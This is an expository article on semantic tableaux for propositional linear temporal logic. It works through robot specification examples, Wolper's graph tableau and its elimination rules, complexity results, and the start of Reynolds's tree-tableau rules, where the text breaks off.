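# Semantic tableaux for propositional linear temporal logic, and their use in checking specifications of autonomous systems

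## Describing an autonomous system's behaviour in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how events must unfold over time, such as that a condition always holds, that something eventually happens, or that one thing stays true until another does. Engineers use it to write requirements for programs, communication protocols, hardware and robots. Its propositional version treats basic statements as indivisible, each either true or false at any moment. A semantic tableau for LTL is a procedure that breaks a formula into parts to search for a sequence of states that makes it true, and either finds one or shows that none exists. Designers can use it to check whether an autonomous system's requirements contradict one another and whether its specified behaviour guarantees a further requirement.

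*Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, defines an autonomous system as one that decides for itself what to do and when. Many such systems have layers. In an unmanned aircraft, an autopilot handles the continuous control of the flight, and a separate decision-maker steps in only when the destination changes or something unexpected happens. Fisher and colleagues observe that this decision-maker rarely, if ever, works from exact sensor readings. Instead, the layers below alert it when a value reaches some threshold, and an alert is either on or off. A logic of true-or-false statements is therefore reasonably suited to describing the decisions, but poorly suited to describing the continuous control.

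A behavioural specification states precisely what an autonomous system must and must not do. Its requirements concern sequences of states because a single state carries too little information. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a robot that has to carry a book to a sofa while staying out of a certain region. "The book is on the sofa" describes the right final state, but a robot that drives through the region can reach that state too. Other tasks have no final state. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a robot that must survey the rooms of a building repeatedly, recharging between rounds.

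The use of temporal logic for this purpose goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli treated each run of a program as a sequence of states and proposed a small logic, with operators for "always" and "eventually", for stating and proving properties of these sequences. The logic applies to programs that should never halt, such as operating systems, and in principle to anything that moves in discrete steps, including programs that control robots.

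### A delivery robot and its traces

The running example is a delivery robot that carries parcels around a building. Five atomic propositions describe it, each a statement that is true or false at each moment and that the logic does not break down further.

| Proposition | True when |
|---|---|
| low | the battery charge is below a set threshold |
| dock | the robot is at its charging dock |
| request | somebody is asking for a delivery |
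| deliver | the robot is handing over a parcel |
| open | the door at the delivery point is open |

A labelling function connects these words to the physical machine. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that assigns to every physical state the set of propositions that hold in it. The function discards everything else about the state, such as the robot's exact position or speed. A trace is the resulting infinite sequence σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. Runs that end are usually extended by repeating the last state forever, so they need no separate treatment.

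The modeller chooses what counts as one step. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever the set of true propositions changes, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as an alternative. The choice affects what a formula means, because "at the next step" refers to the next change under the first convention and to a fixed time later, for example half a second, under the second.

The propositions also differ in who controls them. The robot determines dock by its own movements, but request depends on the people around it, and the door may depend on either. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) separates such propositions, with an external function determining how requests and the status of doors change over time. LTL does not make this distinction, which matters for determining whether any controller could carry out a specification.

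### The operators

The simplest formulas are the atomic propositions. If A and B are formulas, then so are ¬A (not A), A ∧ B (A and B), X A (next A) and A U B (A until B). Write σ, i ⊨ A for "A is true on trace σ at step i". The definition then runs:

- σ, i ⊨ p exactly when p is in σᵢ, for an atomic proposition p.
- σ, i ⊨ ¬A exactly when σ, i ⊨ A fails.
- σ, i ⊨ A ∧ B exactly when σ, i ⊨ A and σ, i ⊨ B.
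- σ, i ⊨ X A exactly when σ, i+1 ⊨ A.
- σ, i ⊨ A U B exactly when there is some j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ B, and σ, k ⊨ A for every k with i ≤ k < j.

The remaining symbols are abbreviations. A ∨ B (or) and A → B (if A then B) have their usual meaning, F A (eventually A) stands for true U A, and G A (always A) stands for ¬F ¬A. So F A is true at step i when A is true at step i or at some later step, and G A is true at step i when A is true at step i and at every later step. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. Pnueli's 1977 logic had only F and G; X and U belong to the version that later became common in computer science.

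The future includes the present, so F dock is true of a robot that is already at its dock. A U B requires B to hold at some point, so a robot that stays away from its dock forever and never delivers anything does not satisfy ¬dock U deliver.

The delivery robot has four requirements:

- R1 = G(low → F dock). Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks.
- R2 = G(request → F deliver). Every request eventually leads to a delivery.
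- R3 = G(deliver → open). The robot hands over parcels only while the door is open.
- R4 = G ¬dock. The robot never docks.

R4 looks odd next to R1. It applies during a trial, when the engineers want the robot out on the floor the whole time.

Now take one short trace and evaluate some formulas on it by hand.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | request | low | low, deliver, open | dock | none |

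X low is true at step 0 because low is in σ₁. The formula ¬dock U deliver is also true at step 0, because deliver is true at step 2 and dock is false at steps 0 and 1. Because of the G in R1, low → F dock must hold at every step. It holds at most steps because low is false there. At steps 1 and 2 low is true, but the robot docks at step 3, so R1 holds. R2 holds because the request at step 0 is followed by the delivery at step 2, and R3 holds because the door is open at the only step with a delivery. R4 fails at step 3. Removing the docking from step 3 makes R4 true but R1 false, since the battery runs low and the robot never docks afterwards.

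Operators can also be nested. G F p means that p is true infinitely often, so after any step p will be true again. F G p means that from some step onwards p is always true. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) use G F for an office robot that must keep returning to each of two offices, and F alone for a break room that it needs to visit only once.

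Small changes to such formulas can greatly change their meaning, and specialists make mistakes too. Tumova and colleagues write ¬G epoxy for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor. By the definitions above, that formula is true if the robot is off the floor for a single step. The avoidance requirement is G ¬epoxy. Manganaris and colleagues want their robot to stay out of the conference room while the room is busy, and write the equivalent of G busy → ¬conference. On the usual reading, where G binds more tightly than →, this constrains only the first step, and only if the room stays busy forever. The intended formula is G(busy → ¬conference). Both are presumably notational slips, but a program would interpret the formulas as written.

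Schön and colleagues build an automatic translator that turns instructions such as "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" into LTL, here F street ∧ G ¬lot with shortened names. The translator selects from fixed options, so its output is always well-formed, but they caution that the formula may still differ in meaning from what the user intended.

A correctly written requirement can still be too strict. R2 makes every request binding, even one withdrawn a step later. The specification in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* instead requires the robot to eventually reach a target only if the request for it persists.

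### Safety and liveness

R3 and R4 forbid things, while R1 and R2 require something to happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this difference precisely in *Defining Liveness*, building on a distinction that Leslie Lamport had described informally in 1977. They treat a property as a set of traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a trace in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a trace in the set.

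R4 is a safety property because once the robot has docked, nothing it does later makes G ¬dock true. R3 is also a safety property, since a delivery at a closed door violates it permanently. R1 is a liveness property because however often the battery has run low without a visit to the dock, the robot can still satisfy R1 by docking at the next step and never running low again. R2 is a liveness property by the same argument.

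A robot's log is finite, so it can show a violation of R3 or R4, but it cannot show a violation of R1 or R2 or confirm any of the four. Quartey notes that a run that has been safe so far does not establish a requirement of the form G ¬b, because the future has no bound. Knowing that a specification rules out every bad trace requires reasoning about all the infinite traces it allows, which is what a tableau does.

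Many useful requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. For example, ¬dock U deliver prohibits docking before the first delivery and requires that a delivery occur. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They say the distinction matters because people prove the two kinds differently. A safety proof shows that every step preserves some condition. A liveness proof needs a well-founded measure, which cannot keep decreasing forever.

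Liveness requirements set no deadline, which is a serious weakness for machines. A robot that docks a year after its battery runs low still satisfies R1, because LTL describes the order of steps but not the time between them. A designer can instead write G(low → (dock ∨ X dock ∨ X X dock)), which allows at most two steps of delay. This requirement is a safety property, since three consecutive steps without docking, starting when the battery is low, are enough to prove a violation. Such formulas become unwieldy for long delays.

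### Satisfiable, valid, entails

A formula is satisfiable if it is true on some trace and valid if it is true on every trace. A formula A entails a formula B if B is true on every trace where A is true.

The conjunction of R1, R2, R3 and R4 is satisfiable, because all four hold on the trace where no proposition is ever true. This is weak evidence that the specification is useful, since on that trace nobody requests anything and the battery never runs low. The formula dock ∧ G(dock → X dock) ∧ F ¬dock, adapted from an example in Reynolds's *A tree-shaped tableau for Linear Time Temporal Logic* (2025), is unsatisfiable. It means that the robot is at the dock, that whenever it is at the dock it is also there at the next step, and that at some point it is away. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but following the steps forward shows that the first two keep the robot at the dock forever,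 which contradicts the third.

One test for satisfiability answers all three questions:

- A is valid if and only if ¬A is unsatisfiable.
- S entails R if and only if S ∧ ¬R is unsatisfiable.

Both hold because exactly one of a formula and its negation is true on any trace. So A is true on every trace exactly when ¬A is true on none. S fails to entail R exactly when some trace satisfies S but not R, which means it satisfies S ∧ ¬R.

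Suppose, for example, that the robot makes at least one delivery and obeys R3. The door must then open at some point if F deliver ∧ R3 entails F open, which we check by testing whether F deliver ∧ R3 ∧ ¬F open is satisfiable. A satisfying trace would need a step with a delivery, where R3 would make open true and ¬F open would make it false. No such trace exists, so the entailment holds. If the test had found one, it would have been a counterexample, a concrete course of events that S permits and R forbids, which is often more useful to an engineer than a bare "no".

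If S is unsatisfiable, then so is S ∧ ¬R for every R, so a contradictory specification entails every requirement. Proving that S entails R is therefore of little use until S is known to be satisfiable.

Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct when exactly the same traces satisfy it and the formula the user intended. Each formula must then entail the other, which two unsatisfiability tests would check. None of these questions requires a description of the robot's machinery, because S is a formula like any other. Model checking, by contrast, starts from a finite description of a system's states and transitions.

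### A tableau for a single moment

Evert Beth and Jaakko Hintikka independently invented semantic tableaux in the 1950s for logic without time, and Raymond Smullyan later simplified them. For propositional logic, the method needs little more than two rules. If a branch contains A ∧ B, both A and B are added to it. If it contains A ∨ B, the branch splits in two, with A on one side and B on the other. An implication A → B is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B, so it also splits the branch. A branch closes if it contains a contradiction, meaning both a proposition and its negation. It stays open if it has no contradiction and no formula remains to break down.

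At one moment, three conditions hold for the delivery robot: either the battery is low or there is a request; if the battery is low, the robot is at the dock; and the robot is not at the dock.

```
(low ∨ request) ∧ (low → dock) ∧ ¬dock
low ∨ request,   low → dock,   ¬dock
├── low
│   ├── ¬low       closed: low and ¬low
│   └── dock       closed: dock and ¬dock
└── request
    ├── ¬low       open
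    └── dock       closed: dock and ¬dock
```

Three of the four branches close. The open branch contains request, ¬low and ¬dock, so the formula is true when there is a request, the battery is not low and the robot is not at the dock. The other two propositions may take either value.

Adding ¬request as a further conjunct closes the remaining open branch, so the enlarged formula is unsatisfiable and, by the reduction above, the original three conditions entail request.

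The procedure always stops because each step replaces a formula with strictly smaller ones, and a finite formula can shrink only finitely many times. When it stops, an open branch guarantees a satisfying assignment. Neither fact carries over directly to temporal logic.

If the specification uses low → F dock instead of low → dock, a branch of the tableau eventually contains F dock. The natural way to break this formula down is to split the branch into one case where dock is true now and another where F dock must be true at the next step. The second case leaves the same formula for the next step. Wolper points out in *The Tableau Method for Temporal Logic* that the formulas therefore no longer get smaller, so the tableau might be infinite. Wolper's remedy is to recognise when the same set of formulas recurs instead of expanding it again.

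A repeated step does not by itself show whether a formula is satisfiable. For example, G ¬dock ∧ F dock is unsatisfiable, but its tableau can have an endless branch with no contradiction. At step 0, G ¬dock puts ¬dock on the branch and carries G ¬dock over to step 1. F dock splits the branch in two. One side makes dock true at step 0 and closes immediately, because it contradicts ¬dock. The other side carries F dock over to step 1, which therefore begins with G ¬dock and F dock, just as step 0 did. The same choice recurs at every later step, so the branch can postpone dock forever. This is possible because F dock is an eventuality, a formula that, like q U p, requires something to become true at some point. Reynolds shows the same problem with G(p ∧ q) ∧ F ¬p, where ¬p can be postponed forever.

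The tableau for F dock ∧ G ¬dock has an endless branch with ¬dock at every step, and so does the tableau for G ¬dock alone. The branch describes a satisfying trace only for G ¬dock, because F dock requires dock to hold eventually. A tableau for LTL therefore has to distinguish a repetition that fulfils its eventualities from one in which they are never fulfilled.

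## The graph tableau: construction and elimination of nodes

Pierre Wolper's graph tableau splits eventualities in the way just described and deals with the endless postponement afterwards. Its first pass builds a finite graph of all the ways to break the formula down, and its second deletes the nodes that no trace could pass through. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the starting node is not deleted. Reynolds (2016), in *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL*, calls it the first tableau for LTL. The version below is from Wolper's 1985 overview.

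### Splitting a formula between now and the next step

The method rests on two identities, where "=" means that both sides are true at the same steps of every trace:

- F p = p ∨ X F p
- q U p = p ∨ (q ∧ X(q U p))

The identity F p = p ∨ X F p holds because a step at or after step i where p is true is either step i itself or a step from i+1 onwards. The identity q U p = p ∨ (q ∧ X(q U p)) holds because, if q U p is true at step i, either p is true there, or q is true there and q U p is still true at step i+1. Since G p abbreviates ¬F ¬p, replacing p with ¬p in the first identity and negating both sides gives G p = p ∧ X G p.

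Each right-hand side combines a condition on the present state with a formula beginning with X, which concerns only the rest of the trace. The identities therefore turn directly into decomposition rules:

| Formula | Replace it with |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A and B together |
| A ∨ B | either A, or B |
| F A | either A, or X F A |
| G A | A and X G A together |
| A U B | either B, or A and X(A U B) together |

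Wolper also has rules for negated formulas. For example, ¬(A U B) becomes ¬B together with ¬A ∨ X ¬(A U B). Sulzmann and Thiemann (*LTL Semantic Tableaux and Alternating ω-automata via Linear Factors*, 2017) avoid most of these rules by first pushing negations inwards until they apply only to atomic propositions, so that ¬F dock becomes G ¬dock.

The identities are true of F and U, but they do not define them. The formula F dock solves the equation Z = dock ∨ X Z, but so does the constant true, because dock ∨ X true is always true. The identity for until also holds for a weaker operator, "A until B, or else A forever", which does not require B ever to happen. A procedure that only applies the rules therefore cannot distinguish "the robot eventually docks" from a formula that is true on every trace, so the tableau can postpone dock forever. G does not have this problem, since the endless branch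 does satisfy G ¬dock. *Tableau Methods for Modal and Temporal Logics* (Goré, 1995) says the gist of any tableau procedure for such logics is that the self-referring identities produce a graph with cycles, and a pruning pass then removes the eventualities that nothing can fulfil.

### Building the graph

Each node of the graph has a label, a set of formulas that must all be true at the same step of the trace. A formula is elementary if it is a literal (an atomic proposition or its negation) or begins with X. The construction repeats the following steps until nothing new appears.

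1. Start with a single node whose label contains only the formula to be tested.
2. If a node contains an unmarked formula that is not elementary, apply the rule for that formula. Each alternative in the rule produces one child. The child's label is the parent's label plus the new formulas, with the decomposed formula now marked.
3. If a node contains only elementary and marked formulas, it is poised. Give it one child, whose label consists of the node's X-formulas with the outer X removed.
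4. Whenever a child would have the same label as an existing node, draw an edge to that node instead of creating another.

Wolper calls poised nodes states, and calls the starting node and all children of poised nodes pre-states. Only edges out of poised nodes move forward in time, so the procedure begins each new step of the trace at a pre-state. If a poised node has no X-formulas, its child has an empty label, which means that the trace may continue in any way.

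The procedure marks each formula it decomposes to avoid decomposing it twice, but keeps the formula in the label because the deletion rules need it. For example, to check whether F(dock ∧ open) is fulfilled, the procedure looks for a node whose label contains dock ∧ open. It would not find one if the construction discarded the conjunction after splitting it.

The example from the end of the previous section, G ¬dock ∧ F dock, produces nine nodes. Below, C stands for this formula and † is a mark.

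| Node | Label | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 2 |
| 2 | C†, G ¬dock, F dock | 3 |
| 3 | C†, G ¬dock†, F dock, ¬dock, X G ¬dock | 4, 5 |
| 4 | C†, G ¬dock†, F dock†, ¬dock, X G ¬dock, dock | (omitted) |
| 5 | C†, G ¬dock†, F dock†, ¬dock, X G ¬dock, X F dock | 6 |
| 6 | G ¬dock, F dock | 7 |
| 7 | G ¬dock†, F dock, ¬dock, X G ¬dock | 8, 9 |
| 8 | G ¬dock†, F dock†, ¬dock, X G ¬dock, dock | (omitted) |
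| 9 | G ¬dock†, F dock†, ¬dock, X G ¬dock, X F dock | 6 |

The starting node, node 1, contains only a conjunction, so node 2 contains both conjuncts. The rule for G then adds ¬dock and X G ¬dock in node 3. The rule for F creates two alternatives, with dock holding now in node 4 and postponed by X F dock in node 5.

Node 5 is poised. Removing the X from its two X-formulas gives G ¬dock and F dock, which become the label of node 6. Node 2 also contains the marked conjunction, so its label differs from that of node 6 and the construction goes through a second round. Node 7 corresponds to node 3, and nodes 8 and 9 repeat the choice between docking now and later. Node 9 is poised, and its child should have the label {G ¬dock, F dock}, which node 6 already has, so the procedure draws an edge back to node 6 and stops. The cycle 6, 7, 9 represents the endless branch.

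Nodes 4 and 8 contain no unmarked formula that still needs a rule, so under a literal reading of step 3 they should have children too. Wolper's drawing of an equivalent example omits these children because both nodes contain a contradiction and the second pass removes them immediately.

### Deleting the impossible nodes

The second pass applies three rules repeatedly until none of them applies any more.

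- **E1.** Delete a node that contains both a proposition and its negation.
- **E2.** Delete a node if all its successors are gone.
- **E3.** Delete a pre-state that contains an eventuality, F B or A U B, if no path through the remaining graph leads from it to a node containing B.

The decomposition rule for A U B ensures that A holds until B does, so E3 does not have to check this. Until a path reaches B, it takes the alternative that puts A into the label and carries A U B over to the next step.

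In the example, E1 deletes nodes 4 and 8, which contain both dock and ¬dock. E2 deletes nothing yet, because node 3 still has node 5 as a successor and node 7 still has node 9. E3 then has no eventuality to check at node 1, a pre-state whose label contains only the conjunction. It deletes node 6, a pre-state containing F dock, because the only paths from node 6 run around the cycle 6, 7, 9, where dock never appears.

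The remaining deletions follow by E2. Nodes 5 and 9 are deleted because they have lost their only successor. Node 7 has then lost both 8 and 9, and node 3 has lost both 4 and 5, so they are deleted too, followed by node 2 and then node 1. Since node 1 is the starting node, the formula is unsatisfiable. Sulzmann and Thiemann redraw the same graph and attribute these last deletions to E3, but by their own definition E3 applies only to pre-states.

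Without E3, the procedure would wrongly accept the endless cycle as a satisfying trace, because every remaining node would have a successor after E1 deleted nodes 4 and 8.

E3 must be tested on the remaining graph. Node 8 contains dock and is two edges away from node 6, so node 6 would pass the test if it were made before E1 deleted node 8. The order of the rules doesn't matter if they are repeated until nothing changes, because E3 is tested again after each deletion.

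The formula from the previous section about a robot that can never leave, dock ∧ G(dock → X dock) ∧ F ¬dock, also requires E3. After E1 removes every node with a contradiction, a loop remains in which dock is true, X dock keeps it true, and F ¬dock is postponed at every step. The hand argument against this formula, which follows the robot step by step, is a proof by induction. Wolper makes the same connection in general. The tableau yields a complete set of axioms for LTL, from which every valid formula can be proved, and the axiom corresponding to E3 is essentially a principle of induction.

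Sulzmann and Thiemann argue that the method can do without marks, which take up space. Their streamlined version applies all the decomposition rules at once, discards contradictions immediately and keeps only the pre-states and poised nodes. On G ¬dock ∧ F dock it produces one pre-state and one poised node pointing back to it. However, dropping the marks requires a change to E3. As worded, the rule would delete the starting node for F(dock ∧ open), because a poised node would contain dock and open separately but never the conjunction. An implementation without marks therefore needs some other record of which eventualities a node fulfils.

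### Reading a satisfying trace from the graph

When the starting node survives, the graph contains a satisfying trace, but not every path through the graph is one. Consider a robot on an endless charging round, which must be at its dock infinitely often and away from it infinitely often:

G F dock ∧ G F ¬dock

The eventualities here concern only literals, so the streamlined version is safe to use. Each of the two G-formulas places its eventuality in the label at every step, so every pre-state contains or produces both F dock and F ¬dock. Each of these can come true now or later, which gives four combinations. Taking both now is a contradiction. The other three are poised nodes:

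| Poised node | Condition now | Eventualities carried over |
|---|---|---|
| a | dock | F ¬dock |
| b | ¬dock | F dock |
| c | none | F dock and F ¬dock |

Nodes a, b and c also carry over the two G-formulas. Every pre-state has all three as children, so the procedure can choose any of them at any step. E3 deletes nothing, because every pre-state containing F dock has an edge to node a, and every pre-state containing F ¬dock has an edge to node b.

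Alternating between a and b gives a trace that satisfies the formula, with the robot at the dock at every even step and away at every odd step. Choosing b forever does not satisfy it, because F dock is postponed at every step and never fulfilled. Choosing c forever does not satisfy it either. E3 deletes a node when an eventuality cannot be fulfilled from it, but it does not remove paths that could fulfill the eventuality and never do.

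Wolper describes an early application that uses the graph as a program, not only as a yes-or-no test. The specification states how the parts of a concurrent program may interact, and the paths through the surviving graph are the runs of a program that meets the specification. As Wolper notes, this works only if something ensures that the program fulfils the eventualities, such as a rule that makes the charging robot alternate between a and b.

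### Why the answer is correct

Wolper proves that a formula is satisfiable if and only if the starting node remains after elimination. Each direction of the proof explains part of the method.

The first direction shows that whenever the procedure deletes a node, no trace can make all the formulas in the node's label true at the same step. The proof goes through the deletions in order and assumes that the claim holds for all the earlier ones.

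- If E1 deleted the node, the label contains a contradiction.
- If E2 deleted a node that is not poised, some decomposition rule produced its children, and by the corresponding identity the node's formulas can all be true only if those of at least one child can. No child's formulas can, so neither can the node's.
- If E2 deleted a poised node, its X-formulas require the next step to satisfy the label of its child. No step can do that.
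- If E3 deleted the node, it contained an eventuality, say F B, that no path could fulfil. Suppose a trace did satisfy the whole label. Following that trace through the graph, and choosing at every split a child whose formulas are true on the trace, gives a path. All nodes on this path have labels that can be true, so none of them has gone. Since F B is true on the trace, B becomes true at some step, and at the first such step the path can take the alternative containing B. The path therefore reaches a node that contains B, contrary to the condition for applying E3.

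So if the starting node is gone, no trace makes the formula true.

The second direction shows how to construct a satisfying trace when the starting node survives. Any path through the surviving graph gives a trace that satisfies everything except possibly the eventualities, if each proposition is true at the poised nodes that contain it and false at the others. This works because E1 has removed every contradiction and E2 has ensured that the path can always continue.

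The path must be chosen more carefully to fulfil the eventualities. We start at a pre-state and pick an eventuality in its label. Because E3 did not delete the pre-state, there is a path from it to a node that fulfils this eventuality. We follow that path and continue to the next pre-state. Its label contains any of the original eventualities not yet fulfilled, since the decomposition rules carry them from step to step. We then pick one of these and repeat. Each round leaves fewer of the original eventualities unfulfilled, so all of them are fulfilled after finitely many rounds.

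Every pre-state therefore has a finite path that fulfils all its eventualities and ends in another pre-state. Joining such paths end to end gives an infinite path. Any eventuality that appears partway through one finite path either comes true before that path ends or appears in its final pre-state, and the next finite path fulfils it.

There are finitely many pre-states, so the joined path eventually revisits one, and from there it can repeat the same segments forever. Every satisfiable LTL formula therefore has a satisfying trace that consists of a finite beginning followed by a finite loop. For an engineer, a satisfiable specification always has an example that fits in a finite file, though the file can be very long.

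### How large the graph can become

The procedure stops because only finitely many labels are possible. Let l be the length of the formula. It has at most l subformulas, and every formula in a label is a subformula, the negation of one, or one of these with an X in front. That makes at most 4l formulas and at most 2^(4l) sets of them, which is Wolper's bound on the number of nodes. (The bound ignores marks. Counting them changes the exponent, but the growth remains exponential.)

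The graph for a particular formula can be much smaller than the bound. For example, G ¬dock ∧ F dock has six symbols, so the bound is 2^24, or 16,777,216 nodes, but the actual graph has nine. Long formulas can still produce very large graphs, and building and pruning them takes time and memory exponential in l in the worst case.

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, in work published in full in 1985. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the program takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A procedure that always decided LTL satisfiability in polynomial time would therefore make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time, which few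 researchers expect to be possible.

LTL satisfiability can be this hard because LTL formulas can describe computations. For a machine with n memory cells, we can use one proposition for each possible content of each cell. A formula of the form G(…) with X inside can specify how each cell's next content depends on the present contents, and an F formula can require that the machine eventually accepts its input. The combined formula's length grows only polynomially with n, and it is satisfiable exactly when the machine accepts. For example, a short formula can make n propositions count upwards as binary digits, so that a satisfying trace has to pass through 2^n different states to fill the counter.

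Since a satisfying trace can be that long, it may seem surprising that polynomial memory is enough. Reynolds explains how it works. Imagine a program that guesses the right choice at each split and follows one path without storing the graph. It needs to remember only

- the current label and the previous one, to check that each move to a new step follows the rules
- the label of the earlier node to which the path is going to return
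- the eventualities from that node that have not yet come true.

Each of these is a set of at most 4l formulas, and the program can discard every other node it has visited, so the memory needed is proportional to l even if the path has exponentially many nodes. Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that any problem a guessing program can solve with a certain amount of memory can also be solved without guessing, using at most about the square of that amount.

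This argument settles the theoretical question, but few people would want to run such a program, because it keeps no record of the labels it has visited and may explore the same ones repeatedly. Wolper's graph uses far more memory but examines each label only once.

Sistla and Clarke also showed that satisfiability is only NP-complete for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G, which means that every satisfiable formula of this kind has a satisfying trace with a short description that a program can check quickly. The delivery robot's requirements R1 to R4 are all of this kind, but the version of R1 with a two-step deadline, G(low → (dock ∨ X dock ∨ X X dock)), is not, because it also uses X.

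### Operators that refer to the past

Some requirements are easier to state by looking backwards. "The robot never delivers anything unless somebody has asked for it" concerns what happened before a delivery. Past operators make this direct. Write Y A ("previously A") for "there was a previous step and A was true at it", and O A ("once A") for "A is true now or was true at some earlier step". The requirement is then

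G(deliver → O request)

With only future operators, it becomes ¬(¬request U (deliver ∧ ¬request)), which says that no delivery occurs while there has never been a request. Both formulas are true on the same traces, but most people will find the second harder to write correctly and check by eye.

The past operators also have expansion identities, such as O A = A ∨ Y O A. Here the postponement goes backwards in time and must end by step 0, where Y O A is false because there is no previous step. Endless postponement is therefore a problem only for the future operators, and E3 needs no counterpart for the past.

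Past operators also complicate the construction, because a new node can impose a condition on a node that the procedure has already built. For example, if a node contains Y request, every node that leads to it by a step in time must contain request. In Wolper's construction, conditions pass only forwards, from a node to its children.

Graham Gough gave a two-pass tableau for LTL with past operators in 1984. As Goré describes it, the method builds a graph of suitable sets of formulas, then prunes the nodes whose eventualities cannot be fulfilled, and Gough automated it in a theorem prover called dp. The standard account is Lichtenstein and Pnueli's *Propositional Temporal Logics*, which presents a tableau procedure and a complete set of axioms for the full logic and marks the parts a reader can omit to get the future-only version. According to Moszkowski's *A Hierarchical Analysis of Propositional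 Temporal Logic Based on Intervals*, Lichtenstein and Pnueli chose tableaux because the same construction proves the axioms complete and gives a practical decision procedure.

### Building only the reachable nodes

Reynolds distinguishes two ways of building a graph tableau. Declarative constructions define all permitted labels in advance and then join those that can follow one another, while incremental ones build only the nodes reachable from the formula being tested. Gough's method is declarative, and Wolper's is incremental.

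In a typical declarative construction, each label settles the truth of every subformula. For the delivery robot's requirements, R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4, a label is fixed by the truth values of the five propositions and of the six temporal formulas at the next step (the four requirements, F dock and F deliver), which gives 2^11 = 2,048 labels. Only 30 of these contain all four requirements. Since all the requirements begin with G, they carry over from each step to the next, so no path from these 30 nodes leads outside them. An incremental construction therefore builds at most 30 of the 2,048 nodes.

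For formulas with only future operators, an incremental construction can build the whole graph in a single pass. Past operators require several passes, because later nodes may add conditions to earlier ones. The procedure then has to replace the earlier nodes with enlarged versions and check that these are still consistent and reachable.

Wolper's rule E3 can safely delete nodes only once the reachable graph is complete, since a node not yet built might fulfil the eventuality. The two-pass method therefore builds every reachable node before it gives an answer, even when the formula has a short satisfying trace near the starting node. Reynolds's tree tableau avoids this by judging each branch separately as it grows, using the LOOP and PRUNE rules to decide whether a repetition is acceptable.

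## The tree tableau: deciding each branch as it is built

The graph tableau method must build the whole graph before it can decide satisfiability, because paths in the graph share nodes. A tree tableau copies a label each time a new path reaches it, so each branch from the root is a separate attempt to build a satisfying trace.

### Schwendimann's one-pass tableau

Schwendimann's *A New One-Pass Tableau Calculus for PLTL* (1998) presented the first tree-shaped tableau for LTL. Copying labels can waste a lot of work, and Reynolds notes that Schwendimann's trees may take doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for graphs. Even so, in a 2010 comparison that Reynolds cites, the tree consistently outperformed Wolper's graph, sometimes by a wide margin.

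The branches of Schwendimann's tree are not fully separate, however. To see why, take a patrol robot that must visit rooms a and b infinitely often and must cross corridor c straight after each visit. It is always in exactly one of the three places. Its specification is

GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G(a → X c) ∧ G(b → X c) ∧ G one

where "one" abbreviates (a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c). The robot can satisfy this by going through c, a, c, b and repeating that round forever.

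In Schwendimann's method, a branch ends when a label would recur, with a link back to the earlier node that has that label. Starting from the corridor, one branch therefore goes to room a and back, and another goes to room b and back. A robot that repeats only one of these loops never visits the other room, but a robot that alternates between them meets the specification. Gaintzarain Ibarmia (2012), in *Invariant-Free Deduction Systems for Temporal Logic*, describes the general difficulty that a loop may leave an eventuality unfulfilled when a larger loop, made by joining it to others, would fulfil it.

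The procedure cannot decide either branch on its own. It passes up an index number and the set of unfulfilled eventualities from each branch, and combines them at the node where the branches meet. It may need the results from both branches before it can decide that node.

### Reynolds's rules

Reynolds (2016), in *A New Rule for LTL Tableaux*, removed this exchange by letting a label occur several times on the same branch. The tableau is a tree whose root contains only the formula being tested. Rules extend each branch until a rule either ticks its last node, accepting the branch, or crosses it, rejecting the branch. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the finished tree contains a tick, so the procedure can stop at the first one.

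Static rules break formulas down within a single step of the trace. They include the decomposition rules of the graph tableau, and further rules deal with implications and negations:

| Formula | Replace it with |
|---|---|
| A → B | either ¬A, or B |
| ¬¬A | A |
| ¬(A ∧ B) | either ¬A, or ¬B |
| ¬(A ∨ B) | ¬A and ¬B together |
| ¬F A | ¬A and X ¬F A together |
| ¬G A | either ¬A, or X ¬G A |
| ¬(A U B) | either ¬A and ¬B together, or ¬B and X ¬(A U B) together |

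The full system has twenty-five rules, but ten would do for a language that has only ¬, ∧, X and U. Unlike Wolper's rules, the static rules remove the formula they break down from the label, so they need no marks. Two further static rules end a branch:

- **EMPTY.** Tick a node whose label is empty. Nothing remains to be satisfied.
- **CONTRADICTION.** Cross a node whose label contains both a formula and its negation.

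Poised nodes are as before, except that their labels must be non-empty and free of contradictions and may contain formulas that begin with ¬X. A poised label may include X-eventualities, such as X F B and X(A U B), which postpone an eventuality to a later step. A later node on the branch, poised or not, fulfils such a formula if its label contains B. For F(dock ∧ open), the node containing dock ∧ open stays on the branch after the tree splits the conjunction.

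Three rules apply to poised nodes, in this order:

- **LOOP.** Tick a poised node v if there is an earlier poised node u on the branch whose label includes everything in v's label, and if every X-eventuality in u's label is fulfilled by some node after u and no later than v.
- **PRUNE.** Cross a poised node w if there are two earlier nodes u and v on the branch, in that order, with exactly the same label as w, and if every X-eventuality in that label that comes true after v and no later than w also came true after u and no later than v.
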